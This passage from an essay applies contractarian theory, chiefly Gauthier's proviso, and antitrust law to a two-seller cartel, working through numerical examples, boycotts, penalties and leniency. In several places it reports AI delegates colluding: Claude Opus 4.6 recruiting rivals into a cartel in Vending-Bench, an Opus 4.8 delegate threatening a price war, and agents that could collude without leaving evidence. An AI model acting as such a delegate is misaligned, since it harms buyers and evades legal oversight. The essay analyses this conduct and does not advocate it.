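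*Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) illustrates this with an example of Gauthier's. Two people fish along a river, and the one upstream dumps waste that kills many of the other's fish. The polluter makes the downstream fisher worse off but would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. So the polluter doesn't take advantage of anyone and doesn't violate the proviso.

According to *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994), the exception requires people who can't avoid worsening someone else's situation to keep that person's loss as small as possible. Hubin and Lambeth object that it still lets people impose a huge loss on someone else to avoid a tiny loss of their own. The two sellers can't use the exception anyway, because each would still earn 1,600 without the agreement and would earn nothing if there were no buyers.

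### Three ways to take the cartel away

Each seller clearly gains through interaction with the buyers, so the remaining question is whether that interaction worsens the buyers' situation. The buyers' surplus under the cartel is 1,800. The table compares this with the surplus they would get if different things were absent.

| What is missing | Buyers' surplus without it | Effect of the cartel by this comparison |
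|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 0 | 1,800 better |
| One seller | 1,800 | No difference |
| Only the agreement | 3,200 | 1,400 worse |

If both sellers were missing, the buyers would have nothing to buy. If only A were missing, B would be a monopolist. It would make 60 units, sell them at 80 and earn 3,600, because making one unit more or fewer would lower its earnings to 3,599. The buyers would therefore face the same price as under the cartel and have the same 1,800.

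The cartel makes its buyers worse off only by comparison with a market where both sellers are present but have no agreement. Gauthier instead compares people's situation with what it would be if the person affecting them were absent. The no-agreement comparison also conflicts with his distinction between worsening people's situation and failing to better it. When a seller makes 30 units instead of 40, the buyers benefit less from its presence, but they are no worse off than if it had never existed.

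The distinction matters for an analogy that the economist Elzinga uses to defend antitrust law in *Are Antitrust Laws Immoral?* (1998). He compares a cartel's customers, who must pay its price or go without, to a robber's victim, who must give up his money or his life. Both face an unpleasant choice, but only the robber's victim would be better off if the other party had not been there.

Hubin and Lambeth raise an objection that seems to help the buyers. They imagine an area with only two slave owners, both cruel, but one crueler than the other. If the less cruel owner were absent, the other would own all the slaves. The less cruel owner therefore doesn't worsen the slaves' situation by Gauthier's test, although slavery is exactly the kind of parasitism the proviso should forbid. Seller A can be excused in the same way, since the buyers would face a monopolist without it. But the cases differ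 once we imagine both owners or both sellers absent, because the slaves would then be free, whereas the buyers would lose their 1,800.

It is also unclear how long an absence to imagine. Hubin and Lambeth point out that if the comparison is with a world where the person never existed, a parent can harm a child very badly without worsening the child's situation. If the absence is only momentary, the proviso may forbid taking an object before someone else who wants it can get to it. For the cartel, a momentary absence makes the test even more lenient. If B has already made 30 units, expecting A to do the same, and A is then absent, the price rises to 110 and the buyers' surplus falls to 450.

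### When the sellers differ or others could replace them

The exact tie at 1,800 depends on the example's assumptions that the sellers have equal and constant costs, that either could supply the whole market, and that nobody else would enter. Relaxing these assumptions can change the verdict in either direction.

Suppose B's cost is 40 per unit while A's is still 20. As a monopolist, A would charge 80 and B would charge 90, so as a cartel they might compromise on 84. The buyers would then purchase 56 units and have a surplus of 1,568, compared with 1,800 if B were absent and 1,250 if A were absent. B therefore violates the proviso and A doesn't, although both signed the same agreement and A may have gained more from it.

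Capacity limits help the sellers' defense. If each seller could make at most 40 units, buyers facing just one seller would get 40 units at a price of 100, for a surplus of 800. They would be 1,000 better off with the cartel.

Suppose the market has room for only two sellers, and a third firm would have taken A's place. Whether A is guilty of worsening the buyers' situation then depends on how that firm, which never entered the market, would have behaved. A worsens their situation if the firm would have competed with B, giving the buyers 3,200, but not if it would have joined B in a cartel.

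In a larger cartel, whether a member violates the proviso depends on whether the cartel would survive without it. If three sellers make 20 units each, the buyers again have 1,800. If any one seller were missing and the other two still colluded, nothing would change for the buyers, so none of the three violates the proviso. But if the cartel would collapse without its organizer, leaving the other two to compete, the organizer's presence leaves the buyers 1,400 worse off. A delegate like Claude Opus 4.6, which recruited its three rivals in Vending-Bench, could therefore violate the proviso while its recruits did not. If a cartel needed every member, all of them would violate it. If it could lose any one member and survive, none would, even though that cartel is more dangerous to buyers.

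A cartel can also fail the test through incompetence. If the original two sellers mistakenly charged 90, the buyers would have 1,250, less than a sensible monopolist would leave them. Some of the language-model agents in the pricing experiments did charge more than the monopoly price, though it is hard to know whether they would have priced more sensibly alone.

### Water holes and new drugs

Nozick's examples show what kind of seller the proviso was meant to restrain. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because the water would have been there without him. This holds even if he became the only owner when the other water holes dried up through no fault of his. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell except on his own terms, even if patients need the drug as badly as travelers need the water,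 because the drug wouldn't have existed without him.

Nozick applies this to groups too, saying that owners may not use their property "in coordination with others" to push people below their baseline. If nobody may buy up all the drinkable water, the owners of separate water holes presumably can't get around the rule by agreeing on a price.

The two sellers are more like the researcher as long as they make their product from materials that anyone could buy. Suppose instead that they own two springs, and that without owners anyone could have drawn the water with effort worth 20 per unit. Travelers would then have taken 120 units, for a baseline surplus of 7,200. Their surplus is 1,800 under the cartel and 3,200 when the owners compete, both below the baseline. The sellers' control of the springs therefore violates the proviso whether or not they collude.

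Nozick also discusses an intermediate case, in which someone finds a useful substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this harms nobody, because no one else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might weaken. By the same reasoning, two firms that pioneered a product might be free to fix its price for a few years but not forever. This would give buyers some protection, but the reason would again be that the sellers were blocking other people, not that they had stopped competing with each other.

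Nozick himself expected little from the proviso in ordinary commerce. He believed that a free market wouldn't actually violate it.

### Lies, sabotage and threats

The proviso does prohibit some of the methods that cartels use. Suppose a city asks for bids to repair a bridge. A bids 150 and pays B to submit a fake bid of 170. The city thinks it has two independent bids and accepts the lower one. If B had stayed away, the city would have received only one bid, advertised again, and found a builder who would do the job for 120. B's fake bid cost the city 30 and earned B a payment, which violates the proviso.

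Whether the fake bid made the city worse off depends on whether the builder from the next county would have done the job for less than 150. If nobody would have, the fake bid changed nothing and passes the test. This fits the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), which paraphrases Gauthier as saying that people have a right not to be coerced or deceived into doing what they wouldn't do voluntarily. A city that would have paid 150 anyway was deceived, but the deception didn't cause it to pay that price.

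Suppose A's delegate sabotages a new firm, C, by disabling its ordering system just before C enters the market. This clearly makes C worse off. But A would have been at least as well off if C had never existed, because it would have kept its cartel profits without having to sabotage anyone. So on a literal reading of the proviso, A is like the upstream polluter and does not violate it against C.

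The part of the test that lets A pass also permits ordinary competition. Each of the two sellers would earn 3,600 if the other didn't exist, so each makes the other much worse off just by being in the market. Neither violates the proviso, because neither gains from the other's presence, and saboteurs will pass the test for the same reason.

Gauthier can condemn the sabotage on two grounds. First, Torek reports that the proviso is supposed to give people an exclusive right to use their own powers without hindrance, and A has hindered C. Second, the buyers may have a complaint. A profits from selling to them, and if C would have entered and competed with B in A's absence, the buyers would have had 3,200 instead of 1,800.

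Whether the proviso forbids threatening a seller that wants to leave the cartel depends on the threat. Damaging the seller's warehouse would violate its rights, but a delegate that threatens a price war, as Opus 4.8 did, is only threatening to compete. The proviso can't forbid that threat without also forbidding competition, even though the threat may be all that keeps the cartel together.

### Is every price-fixer a liar?

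If ordinary price fixing were a form of deception, the proviso might prohibit it along with the fake bid. Elzinga argues that it is, because the members of a cartel present themselves to customers as independent when they are not. He concludes that they bear false witness, however much they raise prices.

He takes this standard from the Bible, but a contractarian could reach a similar conclusion without it. Buyers who see two sellers assume that each chose its own price, and the sellers knowingly benefit from that assumption. Buyers who knew the sellers had coordinated might search longer, bargain harder or wait. So the sellers are getting buyers to pay a price they wouldn't have paid if they had known.

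The obvious reply is that keeping quiet about a price agreement isn't fraud. A seller that posts a price of 80 says nothing about how it set that price. Sellers also keep quiet about their costs, their suppliers' discounts and cheaper shops nearby, and few people would call this deceit. Silence deceives only if the seller had a duty to speak, and anyone who says that sellers have a duty to disclose price agreements must already think that buyers are entitled to know about them.

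Defenders of the argument can answer that sellers often encourage buyers to assume that sellers act independently, for example by advertising that they beat the competition. But buyers may also assume this because price fixing is illegal. If no law or custom forbade cartels, sensible buyers would suspect one whenever two sellers charged the same price, and a silent cartel would deceive far fewer people. The argument from deception therefore works best where a rule against cartels already exists.

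It also misses cartels that operate in the open. If the two sellers announced that they had agreed on 80, the buyers would still purchase 60 units and lose 1,400. OPEC's customers know about its targets and pay anyway. Deception adds to the harm when buyers could have found a better offer, but most of the harm in the two-seller market comes from the lack of competition.

AI delegates could make it harder for sellers to stay silent about price-fixing. A buyer's delegate could ask every seller's delegate whether it had agreed its price with a rival. One that had would need to admit it, lie, or decline to answer, and declining would give the buyer a reason to be suspicious. Asking helps only buyers who have an alternative to buying from the cartel.

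### Amending the proviso

The most direct amendment would replace Gauthier's baseline with the market as it would have been without the agreement. A group would then violate the proviso if its members gained from dealing with people whom their agreement made worse off. This would rule out the two sellers' agreement but still allow the two bakers to share a van. Sharing the van makes the third baker worse off, but the two bakers don't gain from dealing with him. As Torek notes in another context, people don't take advantage of someone unless that person provides the advantage they receive.

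So the amended rule is close to the ordinary idea of collusion, but it is harsher on trade unions. Under it, any union that raised wages at an employer's expense would be in the wrong, even if that employer had been holding wages down.

The amendment is also hard to derive from Gauthier's premises. He gives people the exclusive use of their own powers, which seems to include the freedom not to use them. The buyers have no right to the 20 units that the cartel doesn't make. The amendment would give them a right to have each seller decide separately how much to make, and comparing the buyers' situation with how they would fare in the sellers' absence does not support such a right.

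Gauthier's argument for accepting the original proviso gives a self-interested seller little reason to accept the amendment, which would cost each of the two sellers 200. He argues that victims won't willingly keep agreements whose terms build on past abuse. *24. Morals by Agreement* quotes a passage in which someone whose produce has been seized says of the deal that follows, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." That threat is serious when the deal requires years of cooperation, but it matters little to a seller whose customers pay at the counter and leave.

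The threat is stronger if the buyers share a delegate and the sellers want the efficient deal with fixed fees described earlier. Suppose the buyers' delegate is narrowly compliant and refuses any terms that use the cartel as their starting point. If the sellers insist on those terms, they get no deal and earn 1,800 each from the cartel. If they accept competition as the starting point, they earn about 1,867 each. They therefore have a reason to accept the amendment, since each of them gains about 67 by doing so.

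But the sellers' delegates could be just as stubborn and insist on 2,400 each. The buyers would then have to choose between 2,400 with the deal and 1,800 without it. Gauthier answers this kind of pressure when he criticizes the economist James Buchanan for letting bargaining start from what people could get by preying on one another. As Torek explains it, Gauthier thinks the threat to return to predation is unreal, because returning to it would benefit nobody. The sellers' threat is more believable, because if the talks fail, each of them earns more by keeping the cartel than by competing.

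Another amendment would apply the absence test to groups as well as individuals. It would handle the slave owners correctly, since the slaves would be free if both owners were absent. A self-interested seller could easily accept it, because it would protect them from gangs whose members could otherwise excuse themselves by blaming the others. But it wouldn't help the buyers, because they would have no surplus at all if the whole group of sellers were absent.

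The libertarian contractarian Jan Narveson reads the proviso more narrowly than Gauthier. On his view, roughly, one worsens people's situation by damaging or taking what they already have, typically through force or fraud, but not by declining to offer them something. The saboteur and the slave owners therefore worsen others' situation, regardless of who else might have been around. The cartel doesn't, because its buyers keep their money until they choose to spend it, and they never owned the lower price. Sellers have good reason to accept this version, since it protects their property and lets them keep their cartel profits.

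Lehning's more general complaint is that the rights in Gauthier's theory do not come from an agreement. He thinks the theory would be stronger if people first agreed on their rights and then bargained from there. Buyers could then ask for protection against cartels as one of the terms. A seller that considered only its own market would refuse, but it also has to buy steel, electricity and freight, and cartels in those markets may cost it more than its own brings in.

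## Would self-interested people all agree to forbid cartels?

Almost everyone sells in one market and buys in many. A nurse sells her work to a hospital and spends her wages on food, rent, fuel and clothes. The best contractarian argument against cartels starts from this fact. In it, people compare two whole economies, one that permits cartels and one that forbids them, and choose the one that leaves them better off.

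The economist Vanberg (2009) argues in *Consumer Welfare, Total Welfare and Economic Freedom* that citizens could all accept a ban on cartels, since each can expect to gain more as a buyer than they give up as a seller. Producers would all like to escape competition, but they have no common interest in allowing cartels, because a cartel in one industry harms the industries that need its products. As consumers, however, people all gain when producers compete.

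### The Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma

Everyone would like to sell as a monopolist and buy from competitors. Esposito and Pessina name this problem in *How the Consumer Welfare Standard Solves the Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their example, two people live on an island. Robinson gathers 10 units of water and Friday gathers 10 coconuts. Each man's well-being is the square root of the product of his water and his coconuts, so he wants some of both. If they bring everything to market, they swap half the water for half the coconuts, and each has a well-being of 5.

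Robinson can do better by hiding 8 units of water. Water then looks scarce, and he gets 5 coconuts for one unit. He ends up with 9 units of water and 5 coconuts, for a score of 6.7, while Friday scores 2.2. If Friday also hides 8 coconuts, they trade one for one and each scores 3. Each man therefore scores higher by hiding, whatever the other does, but both score higher if neither hides than if both do.

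A rule against hiding works only if someone can find the hidden goods. Esposito and Pessina add a third islander, Robina, who can watch just one of the men at a time and keeps any hidden goods she finds. By their calculation, a man then does equally well by hiding or being honest, and the rule helps the men settle on honesty because each knows what to expect of the other. This calculation understates the penalty because it scores the goods a hider keeps on average. A hider with an honest partner actually ends up with either 6.7 or 2.2, which average about 4.5, less than the 5 he would get by being honest.

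Friday gets a bad deal on the island because he doesn't know about the hidden water. In this model, two fully informed traders always share the goods equally. The two-seller market is different, because buyers would still pay 80 even if they knew everything about the cartel.

### Ten industries

The sellers' figures show how much a general ban could be worth. In a simple example, there are ten groups of equal size, and the members of each group own both firms in a different industry. Each industry works like the two-seller market, and each group buys a tenth of what every industry makes, including its own. For simplicity, prices in one industry don't affect demand in the others.

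If one industry forms a cartel, its owners gain 400 and its buyers lose 1,400. The owners' group does a tenth of the buying, so it loses 140 as a buyer, for a net gain of 260. Each of the other nine groups loses 140. If all ten industries form cartels, each group gains 400 once and loses 140 ten times, for a net loss of 1,000. The table shows one group's net gain or loss relative to competition in every industry.

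| This group's industry | The other nine compete | The other nine have cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Competes | 0 | −1,260 |
| Has a cartel | +260 | −1,000 |

Each group gains 260 by having its own cartel, whatever the others do, but all ten are better off if none has a cartel than if all do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means letting one's own firms compete.

Utilitarians already had a reason to object to the 1,000 of value that each cartel destroys, and the example gives contractarians one too. Vanberg points out that people have little reason to welcome a policy just because it raises a total. They want to know what they will get from it themselves. Here, each group can see that it would be 1,000 worse off if every group formed a cartel.

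The argument also does not depend on which baseline is used to judge whether a cartel makes its buyers worse off. Even if every group starts bargaining with a working cartel and will give it up only for something better, all ten groups gain by agreeing to a ban. Reliable delegates would make cartels in every group more realistic than they may have seemed when distrust broke up so many of them.

Every group would still prefer a ban with an exception for itself. Two groups could gain by exempting each other, since each would receive 400 and lose 280 to the two cartels. With three exempt industries, each of the three groups would lose a net 20. We should therefore expect firms to support a general ban while lobbying for exemptions.

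Vanberg accepts that cartel members won't agree that enforcing the ban against them serves their interests. He replies that they had reason to accept the rule for its general benefits, and that accepting it binds them later. A constrained maximizer that expects the other groups to comply would agree, but a straight maximizer would take the 260.

### Whose losses should the rule count?

Agreeing to ban cartels leaves open what the ban should forbid. An authority using a consumer welfare standard judges a business practice by its effect on buyers in that market, while one using a total welfare standard adds the sellers' gains to the buyers' losses. The two sellers' cartel fails both standards.

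Esposito and Pessina argue that self-interested people would choose the consumer standard. On their island, both standards favor the same outcome, in which neither man hides anything. But they think the consumer standard is easier to apply and creates a reciprocal duty. Each person puts the customers' interests first when selling and can expect the same treatment when buying.

The ten groups might choose differently if an agreement between sellers also lowered their costs. Suppose two sellers could cut their cost from 20 to 8 per unit only by making such an agreement. Together they would then make 66 units and charge 74. Compared with competition at the old cost, the sellers would gain 1,156 and the buyers would lose 1,022, so the agreement fails the consumer standard but passes the total standard. If all ten industries made similar agreements, each group would gain 134, so ten equal groups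 would do better to allow them.

The stronger argument for the consumer standard is that it is easier to apply. Sellers who want to fix prices have an incentive to exaggerate their savings. If the new cost were 10 instead of 8, each group would lose about 63 from such agreements rather than gain 134. An authority that can't reliably tell these costs apart may do better by considering only the effect on buyers.

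The debate continues among antitrust scholars. *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2026) compares the consumer welfare standard with one that protects competition itself, and finds more overlap than people usually acknowledge.

### Who would refuse?

All ten groups gain from the ban because they buy equal amounts. A group that bought much less would lose less to other groups' cartels. When all ten industries have cartels, buyers lose 14,000 altogether, so a group that gains 400 from its own cartel comes out ahead if it buys less than about 2.9 percent of all goods (400/14,000). For example, a group that buys 2 percent loses 280, which leaves it 120 better off with cartels everywhere than with a ban.

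The owners of an industry could plausibly be such a group if they saved most of their income, or lived abroad and spent it there. A purely self-interested group in this position has no reason to accept the ban unless it gets something in return.

The other nine groups could pay the reluctant group to agree. Universal cartels would cost them 10,120 in total, so they could easily afford the 120. But if the ban requires everyone's consent, the reluctant group can ask for far more. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (Econlib), that when a decision must be unanimous, each voter has a monopoly on his or her own consent and can try to obtain the entire benefit of the agreement.

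Whether the reluctant group deserves any payment depends on the baseline. If the bargaining starts from competition, the ban takes nothing from it.

### Choosing before knowing one's place

Buchanan and Tullock's answer to such conflicts is to have people choose long-lasting rules. People can't predict which side of a lasting rule they will later be on, so self-interest leads them to choose rules that work well for someone who is sometimes on each side.

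This doesn't require anyone to pretend. Econlib gives the example of rules about who pays for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so they can probably agree on rules that treat both sides reasonably.

The same uncertainty could persuade the group that buys only 2 percent. It gains 120 from universal cartels if its position lasts, but loses 1,000 if it becomes an ordinary group that buys a tenth of everything. That might happen if its industry shrinks, or if its owners' children work in other trades and spend more of what they earn. If the group thinks the chance of this is more than about 11 percent, it should prefer the ban.

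Buchanan's argument relies only on mutual advantage, because people consult only their own interests and use everything they know. This also limits the argument, since Buchanan and Tullock concede that members of a dominant group who expect to stay dominant would have no economic reason to give others an equal say in making the rules. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* leaves open whether uncertainty is enough to make unanimous agreement possible. Better forecasting could make agreement harder, since a firm whose AI models can predict its position twenty years ahead has less need to insure against losing it.

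Uncertainty also fades as events unfold. A firm that agreed to the ban because it might have become the victim of a cartel may later be very well placed to form one. Buchanan's argument explains why the firm would have agreed, but the firm still needs a reason to comply.

### People with nothing to sell

A ban protects people who buy but have nothing to sell, such as a retired person living on savings, as long as sellers charge everyone the same price. But the ten groups don't need these buyers' agreement, because the buyers have no cartel to give up. So the groups could do even better with a ban that leaves these buyers out.

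Suppose two firms owned by members of the ten groups sell an eleventh product, perhaps phone calls from prison, only to people outside those groups. A cartel in this market would earn its owners 400 and cost the prisoners 1,400. The ten groups would lose nothing as buyers, so they would have no self-interested reason to forbid it. Even a complete ban would do little for people with no money, because they can't afford the product at the competitive price either.

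These people depend on others having reasons to protect them. Some of the owners may have relatives in prison or care about prisoners anyway. A ban without exceptions might also be easier to enforce. In Buchanan's account, people are uncertain about their own future positions, which gives them some reason to protect anyone whose position they might one day share, such as the old and perhaps prisoners. They have much less reason to protect someone with a disability from birth, since everyone choosing the rules already knows whether they have it.

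John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon count people without power, such as prisoners, from the start. Rawls imagines people choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they are. Liberty Fund (2013) explains that this keeps them from rigging the rules in their own favor. Someone who might turn out to be a prisoner would have good reason to oppose exempting prison calls from a ban on cartels. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and a prisoner could reasonably reject one that lets firms overcharge him because he has no power. Both theories can therefore provide a direct objection to the prison cartel. But Rawls asks people to set aside what they know about their own advantages, and Scanlon assumes that they want to be able to justify themselves to others. Gauthier wanted an argument that would also persuade someone who wouldn't set aside that knowledge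 and had no wish to justify himself.

### Must firms refrain from exploiting market failures?

The philosopher Joseph Heath derives a ban on price fixing from the purpose of competition. *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath 2007) describes competition as a collective action problem that society deliberately leaves unsolved. Runners might all prefer to train less, since the most talented would still win, but spectators benefit when the runners train hard. Price competition likewise helps the sellers' customers and anyone else who uses prices to judge how scarce things are.

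On this view, a firm may take a rival's customers by charging less, but it may not profit from the market's failures. Heath's example is a group of paprika producers in Hungary in 1994, who improved the color of their product by grinding in old paint, much of which contained lead. They profited because buyers couldn't see what was in the jar. A cartel also profits from a market failure, in this case the lack of competition it has created.

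The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Heath's later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, stresses that he bases these rules on efficiency and not on rights or fairness. His test for a healthy competition is whether its benefits to others outweigh the competitors' losses. This test doesn't require mutual advantage, although Heath does think that much of morality consists of rules that restrain self-interest for everyone's benefit. A utilitarian could accept the test, but a self-interested seller will want something in return. In the ten-group example, the seller benefits from the rules only if it buys enough from other industries.

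*The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) agrees with Heath that the economic case for markets is ethical, because it relies on the claim that satisfying consumers' preferences is good. Someone who cares only about their own preferences needn't accept that claim either.

Heath models good conduct on sport, where a good sport doesn't start playing dirty because an opponent does. If firms should behave the same way, he asks more of them than Gauthier does. Suppose the other nine industries all have cartels. A constrained maximizer in the tenth would be free to form one too, reducing its loss from 1,260 to 1,000. A firm that followed this sporting ideal would keep competing, even though mutual advantage gives it no reason to.

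A rule based on efficiency probably wouldn't always forbid cartels either. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that Heath's approach doesn't work in actual markets, and one of Heath's own arguments against Gauthier suggests why. Real markets never meet all the conditions for perfect competition, and once they fail to meet one, Heath notes, meeting more of the others won't necessarily make them more efficient. Suppose that making each unit in the two-seller market does 60 of damage to people living near the factory. The cartel's 20-unit cut in output then prevents 1,200 of damage and loses only 1,000 of value, so it produces a net gain of 200, although customers still pay more.

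### Refusing to deal with colluders

Even if every group accepts the ban, each can still gain 260 by breaking it. The state can punish cartels, but Gauthier's remedy is for cooperators to exclude cheats. Buyers, or their delegates, could refuse to deal with any seller whose delegate is disposed to collude.

A fairly small boycott could be enough to deter the cartel, which raises the two sellers' joint profit from 3,200 to 3,600. If more than a ninth of their customers refused to buy from a cartel, and those customers were typical, the sellers would earn less than 3,200 from the rest. Each seller would then do better with a delegate that cuts output only when this doesn't harm buyers.

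Buyers first have to detect which sellers are disposed to collude. Their delegates could ask to inspect a seller's code or demand an attestation before trading. Buyers need to know how the seller's delegate responds when a rival suggests a higher price, because excluding every delegate that keeps its agreements would also exclude the bakers who share a van. They also need to know that the seller actually uses the program they inspected.

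Buyers also need alternatives. A buyer who values a unit at 100 loses 20 by refusing to pay 80, unless a third seller outside the cartel charges less. Heath explains that a lone seller can make a believable take-it-or-leave-it offer, whereas a seller with a competitor usually can't. By acting together, the two sellers gain the power of a lone seller.

Finally, buyers need to coordinate, because each would rather leave the boycott to others. A buyer who refuses alone gives up a gain of 20 and probably won't change the price. Buyers' delegates could overcome this as the sellers' delegates do, by reading one another's code and refusing together. They would have to be constrained maximizers too, because once the cartel has formed, each buyer does better by paying 80 than by going without. Heath warns, however, that buyers who band together to hold out for lower prices also distort the market.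 Delegates that can organize a boycott against a cartel could use the same methods to push down honest sellers' prices.

The ten groups could threaten a harsher punishment, which is to stop selling to any group whose industry has a cartel. At competitive prices, each group gets a consumer surplus of 320 from each industry, so losing access to the other nine would cost the offender 2,880, far more than the 260 it gained from its cartel. But each of the nine industries would also lose 320 in profit by turning the offender away, to stop a cartel that costs that industry's owners only 140. Nobody has to carry out the threat if it is believable, but otherwise each industry has a reason to keep selling and leave the punishment to the others.

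A cartel over a necessity can defeat a buyers' boycott even when buyers detect it and coordinate perfectly. Suppose two companies make the only treatment for a fatal disease and agree to raise its price from 60 dollars a month to 500. Patients who can find the money will pay, because otherwise they will die. The companies know this, so they have no reason to believe that a ninth of the patients will refuse. People who don't need the drug could boycott the companies' other products, but they would be giving up those products to protect someone else. A cartel of electricity suppliers would be even harder to boycott, because it could cut off the power to any firm that joined.

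## How antitrust law protects the people outside the agreement

Patients who will die without a drug can't boycott the companies that make it, but the state can prosecute those companies for agreeing on a price. It doesn't need the companies' consent or anything to offer them. Lawmakers also chose what to compare the buyers' position with, a question on which Gauthier's proviso gave the buyers no help. Antitrust law compares it with what it would have been if the sellers had competed, so the sellers can't defend themselves by pointing out that the buyers would have nothing without them.

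### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would forbid almost any business deal, since a baker who promises to buy all his flour from one mill can no longer buy from the others. Courts therefore read it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that they judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

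Antitrust law treats price fixing more harshly. Under the per se rule, an agreement among competitors to fix prices, restrict output, divide up customers or rig bids is illegal whatever its members' reasons and however fair their prices. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Large oil companies in the Midwest had arranged to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners, who would otherwise have sold it cheaply and pulled the price down. The companies held back supply, much as the two sellers do when they agree to make 30 units each. The Supreme Court reinstated their convictions and refused to accept "the age-old cry of ruinous competition and competitive evils" as a defense, in a passage quoted in *Morality and Antitrust* (Stucke, 2006).

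The per se rule sometimes catches agreements that hurt nobody. If two of the sixty sellers in a competitive market agreed on a higher price, their customers would go elsewhere. The Supreme Court accepts this because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The rule also spares courts from working out what the competitive price would have been, and it gives sellers less reason to invent excuses. Under federal guidelines from 2000, since withdrawn, sellers who merely coordinated their prices or output couldn't escape the rule by pointing to cost savings. They had to combine some of their operations.

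Two carmakers that build a battery plant together are combining operations, so a court would apply the rule of reason to the plant. It could still rule that a clause fixing the prices of the cars they already sell is illegal. Antitrust law would allow the two bakers to share their van.

The European Union's main rule against cartels is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, such as price fixing, limits on production and market sharing. Its third paragraph allows agreements that improve production or distribution or promote technical progress, as long as consumers receive "a fair share of the resulting benefit". The restrictions must be indispensable and must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Joint research often meets these conditions. *Enabling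 Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a European regulation according to which such research can be expected to bring consumers better products, earlier launches or lower prices.

Gauthier also requires fair shares, but only among the people whose agreement a venture needs, so his rule gave the buyers nothing. Article 101 reserves a share for buyers even though the venture doesn't need their agreement. The treaty's drafters could simply require this, whereas Gauthier would have had to show that self-interested sellers have a reason to accept it.

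Article 101(2) voids prohibited agreements, and American courts won't enforce a cartel's terms either. If A promises to make 30 units and makes 40, B can't sue. This hinders sellers who need a judge to hold each other to their word, but it barely affects delegates that have read each other's code, or constrained maximizers, who would have kept the agreement anyway. To stop them, the state has to make the agreement unprofitable.

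### What a penalty has to cost

Criminal violations of the Sherman Act carry maximum penalties of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for individuals, and a $100 million fine for corporations, according to the Justice Department's manual for federal prosecutors. The maximum fine rises to twice the gain from the crime or twice the victims' loss if either is larger. The Justice Department's *Sherman Act Violations Resulting in Criminal Fines & Penalties* lists fines far above $100 million, including $925 million for Citicorp in 2017 over foreign currency trading and $500 million for the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in 1999 over vitamins. Victims can also sue for three times their damages. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it can't send anyone to prison.

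The cartel brings each of the two sellers an extra 200 per period. Suppose the authorities have a 15 percent chance of catching and punishing any one period of collusion. This is plausible for human cartels, since the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that the chance of getting caught in a given year was at most 13 to 17 percent. A seller's expected penalty exceeds its gain only if the penalty for each period of collusion is more than 200/0.15, or about 1,333.

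With a penalty of 1,400, each seller expects to lose 210 per period. Each then expects to earn 1,590 if both make 30 units and 1,600 if both make 40. The sellers are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both do better by making 40 units. A constrained maximizer has no mutually beneficial agreement to keep, so it will make 40 units, as a straight maximizer would. An agent that keeps prices high out of habit won't respond to the penalty, though its principal may replace it.

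The American maximums are high enough to do this if detection is reasonably likely. Suppose the example's figures are in millions of dollars. The cartel overcharges its buyers by 1,200 per period. A court could fine each seller up to 2,400. Triple damages would come to 3,600, or 1,800 each if the sellers split them equally. The fine and damages would then total 4,200 per seller, about three times what is needed. But if the chance of detection drops below about 4.8 percent, even the combined maximum is too low. The chance might be that small for delegates that collude without leaving emails or hotel bills for investigators to find.

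Stucke doubts that penalties work this neatly on people. He sees no clear evidence that decades of rising penalties have achieved the right level of deterrence, and he questions whether executives weigh the costs and benefits of a crime as deterrence theory requires. A delegate may fit the theory better than an executive if its principal tells it to subtract expected fines from profits. If the principal leaves fines out, they won't deter the delegate from colluding.

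### Rewarding the first to confess

Prosecutors can catch more cartels by turning their members against each other. Under a leniency program, the first member to report a cartel escapes prosecution and the others face penalties. Since 1993, the United States has automatically granted leniency to a qualifying company that comes forward before an investigation begins.

Suppose the penalty is only 1,000 per period of collusion. Without leniency, the expected penalty is 150, so the cartel still leaves each seller 50 better off. Now let each seller choose between confessing and staying silent after one period of collusion. A lone confessor pays nothing, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows expected penalties, with A's first. (It leaves out the ordinary damages that a confessor would still owe its customers in the United States.)

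| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 150, 150 | 1,000, 0 |
| **A confesses** | 0, 1,000 | 500, 500 |

Confessing is better for each seller whatever the other does, so the leniency program has put them in the position of the two prisoners. If they are straight maximizers who treat this as a single choice, both would confess and expect to pay 500, which is more than the 200 they gained. They would foresee this and not form the cartel. Any penalty above 400 is enough to deter them.

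Two constrained maximizers that recognize each other both stay silent. Each expects to pay 150 and still has a net gain of 50. The penalty still has to exceed 1,333 to deter them. So leniency cuts the necessary penalty by more than two thirds for straight maximizers, but doesn't reduce it for constrained maximizers that are sure of each other.

A and B must each be very sure that the other will stay silent. If c is the chance that B will confess, A's expected penalty for staying silent is 150 + 850c, which is less than 200 only when c is below about 6 percent. Few human conspirators could be that confident. Delegates that can prove things about each other's code could be, but only about choices that the code controls.

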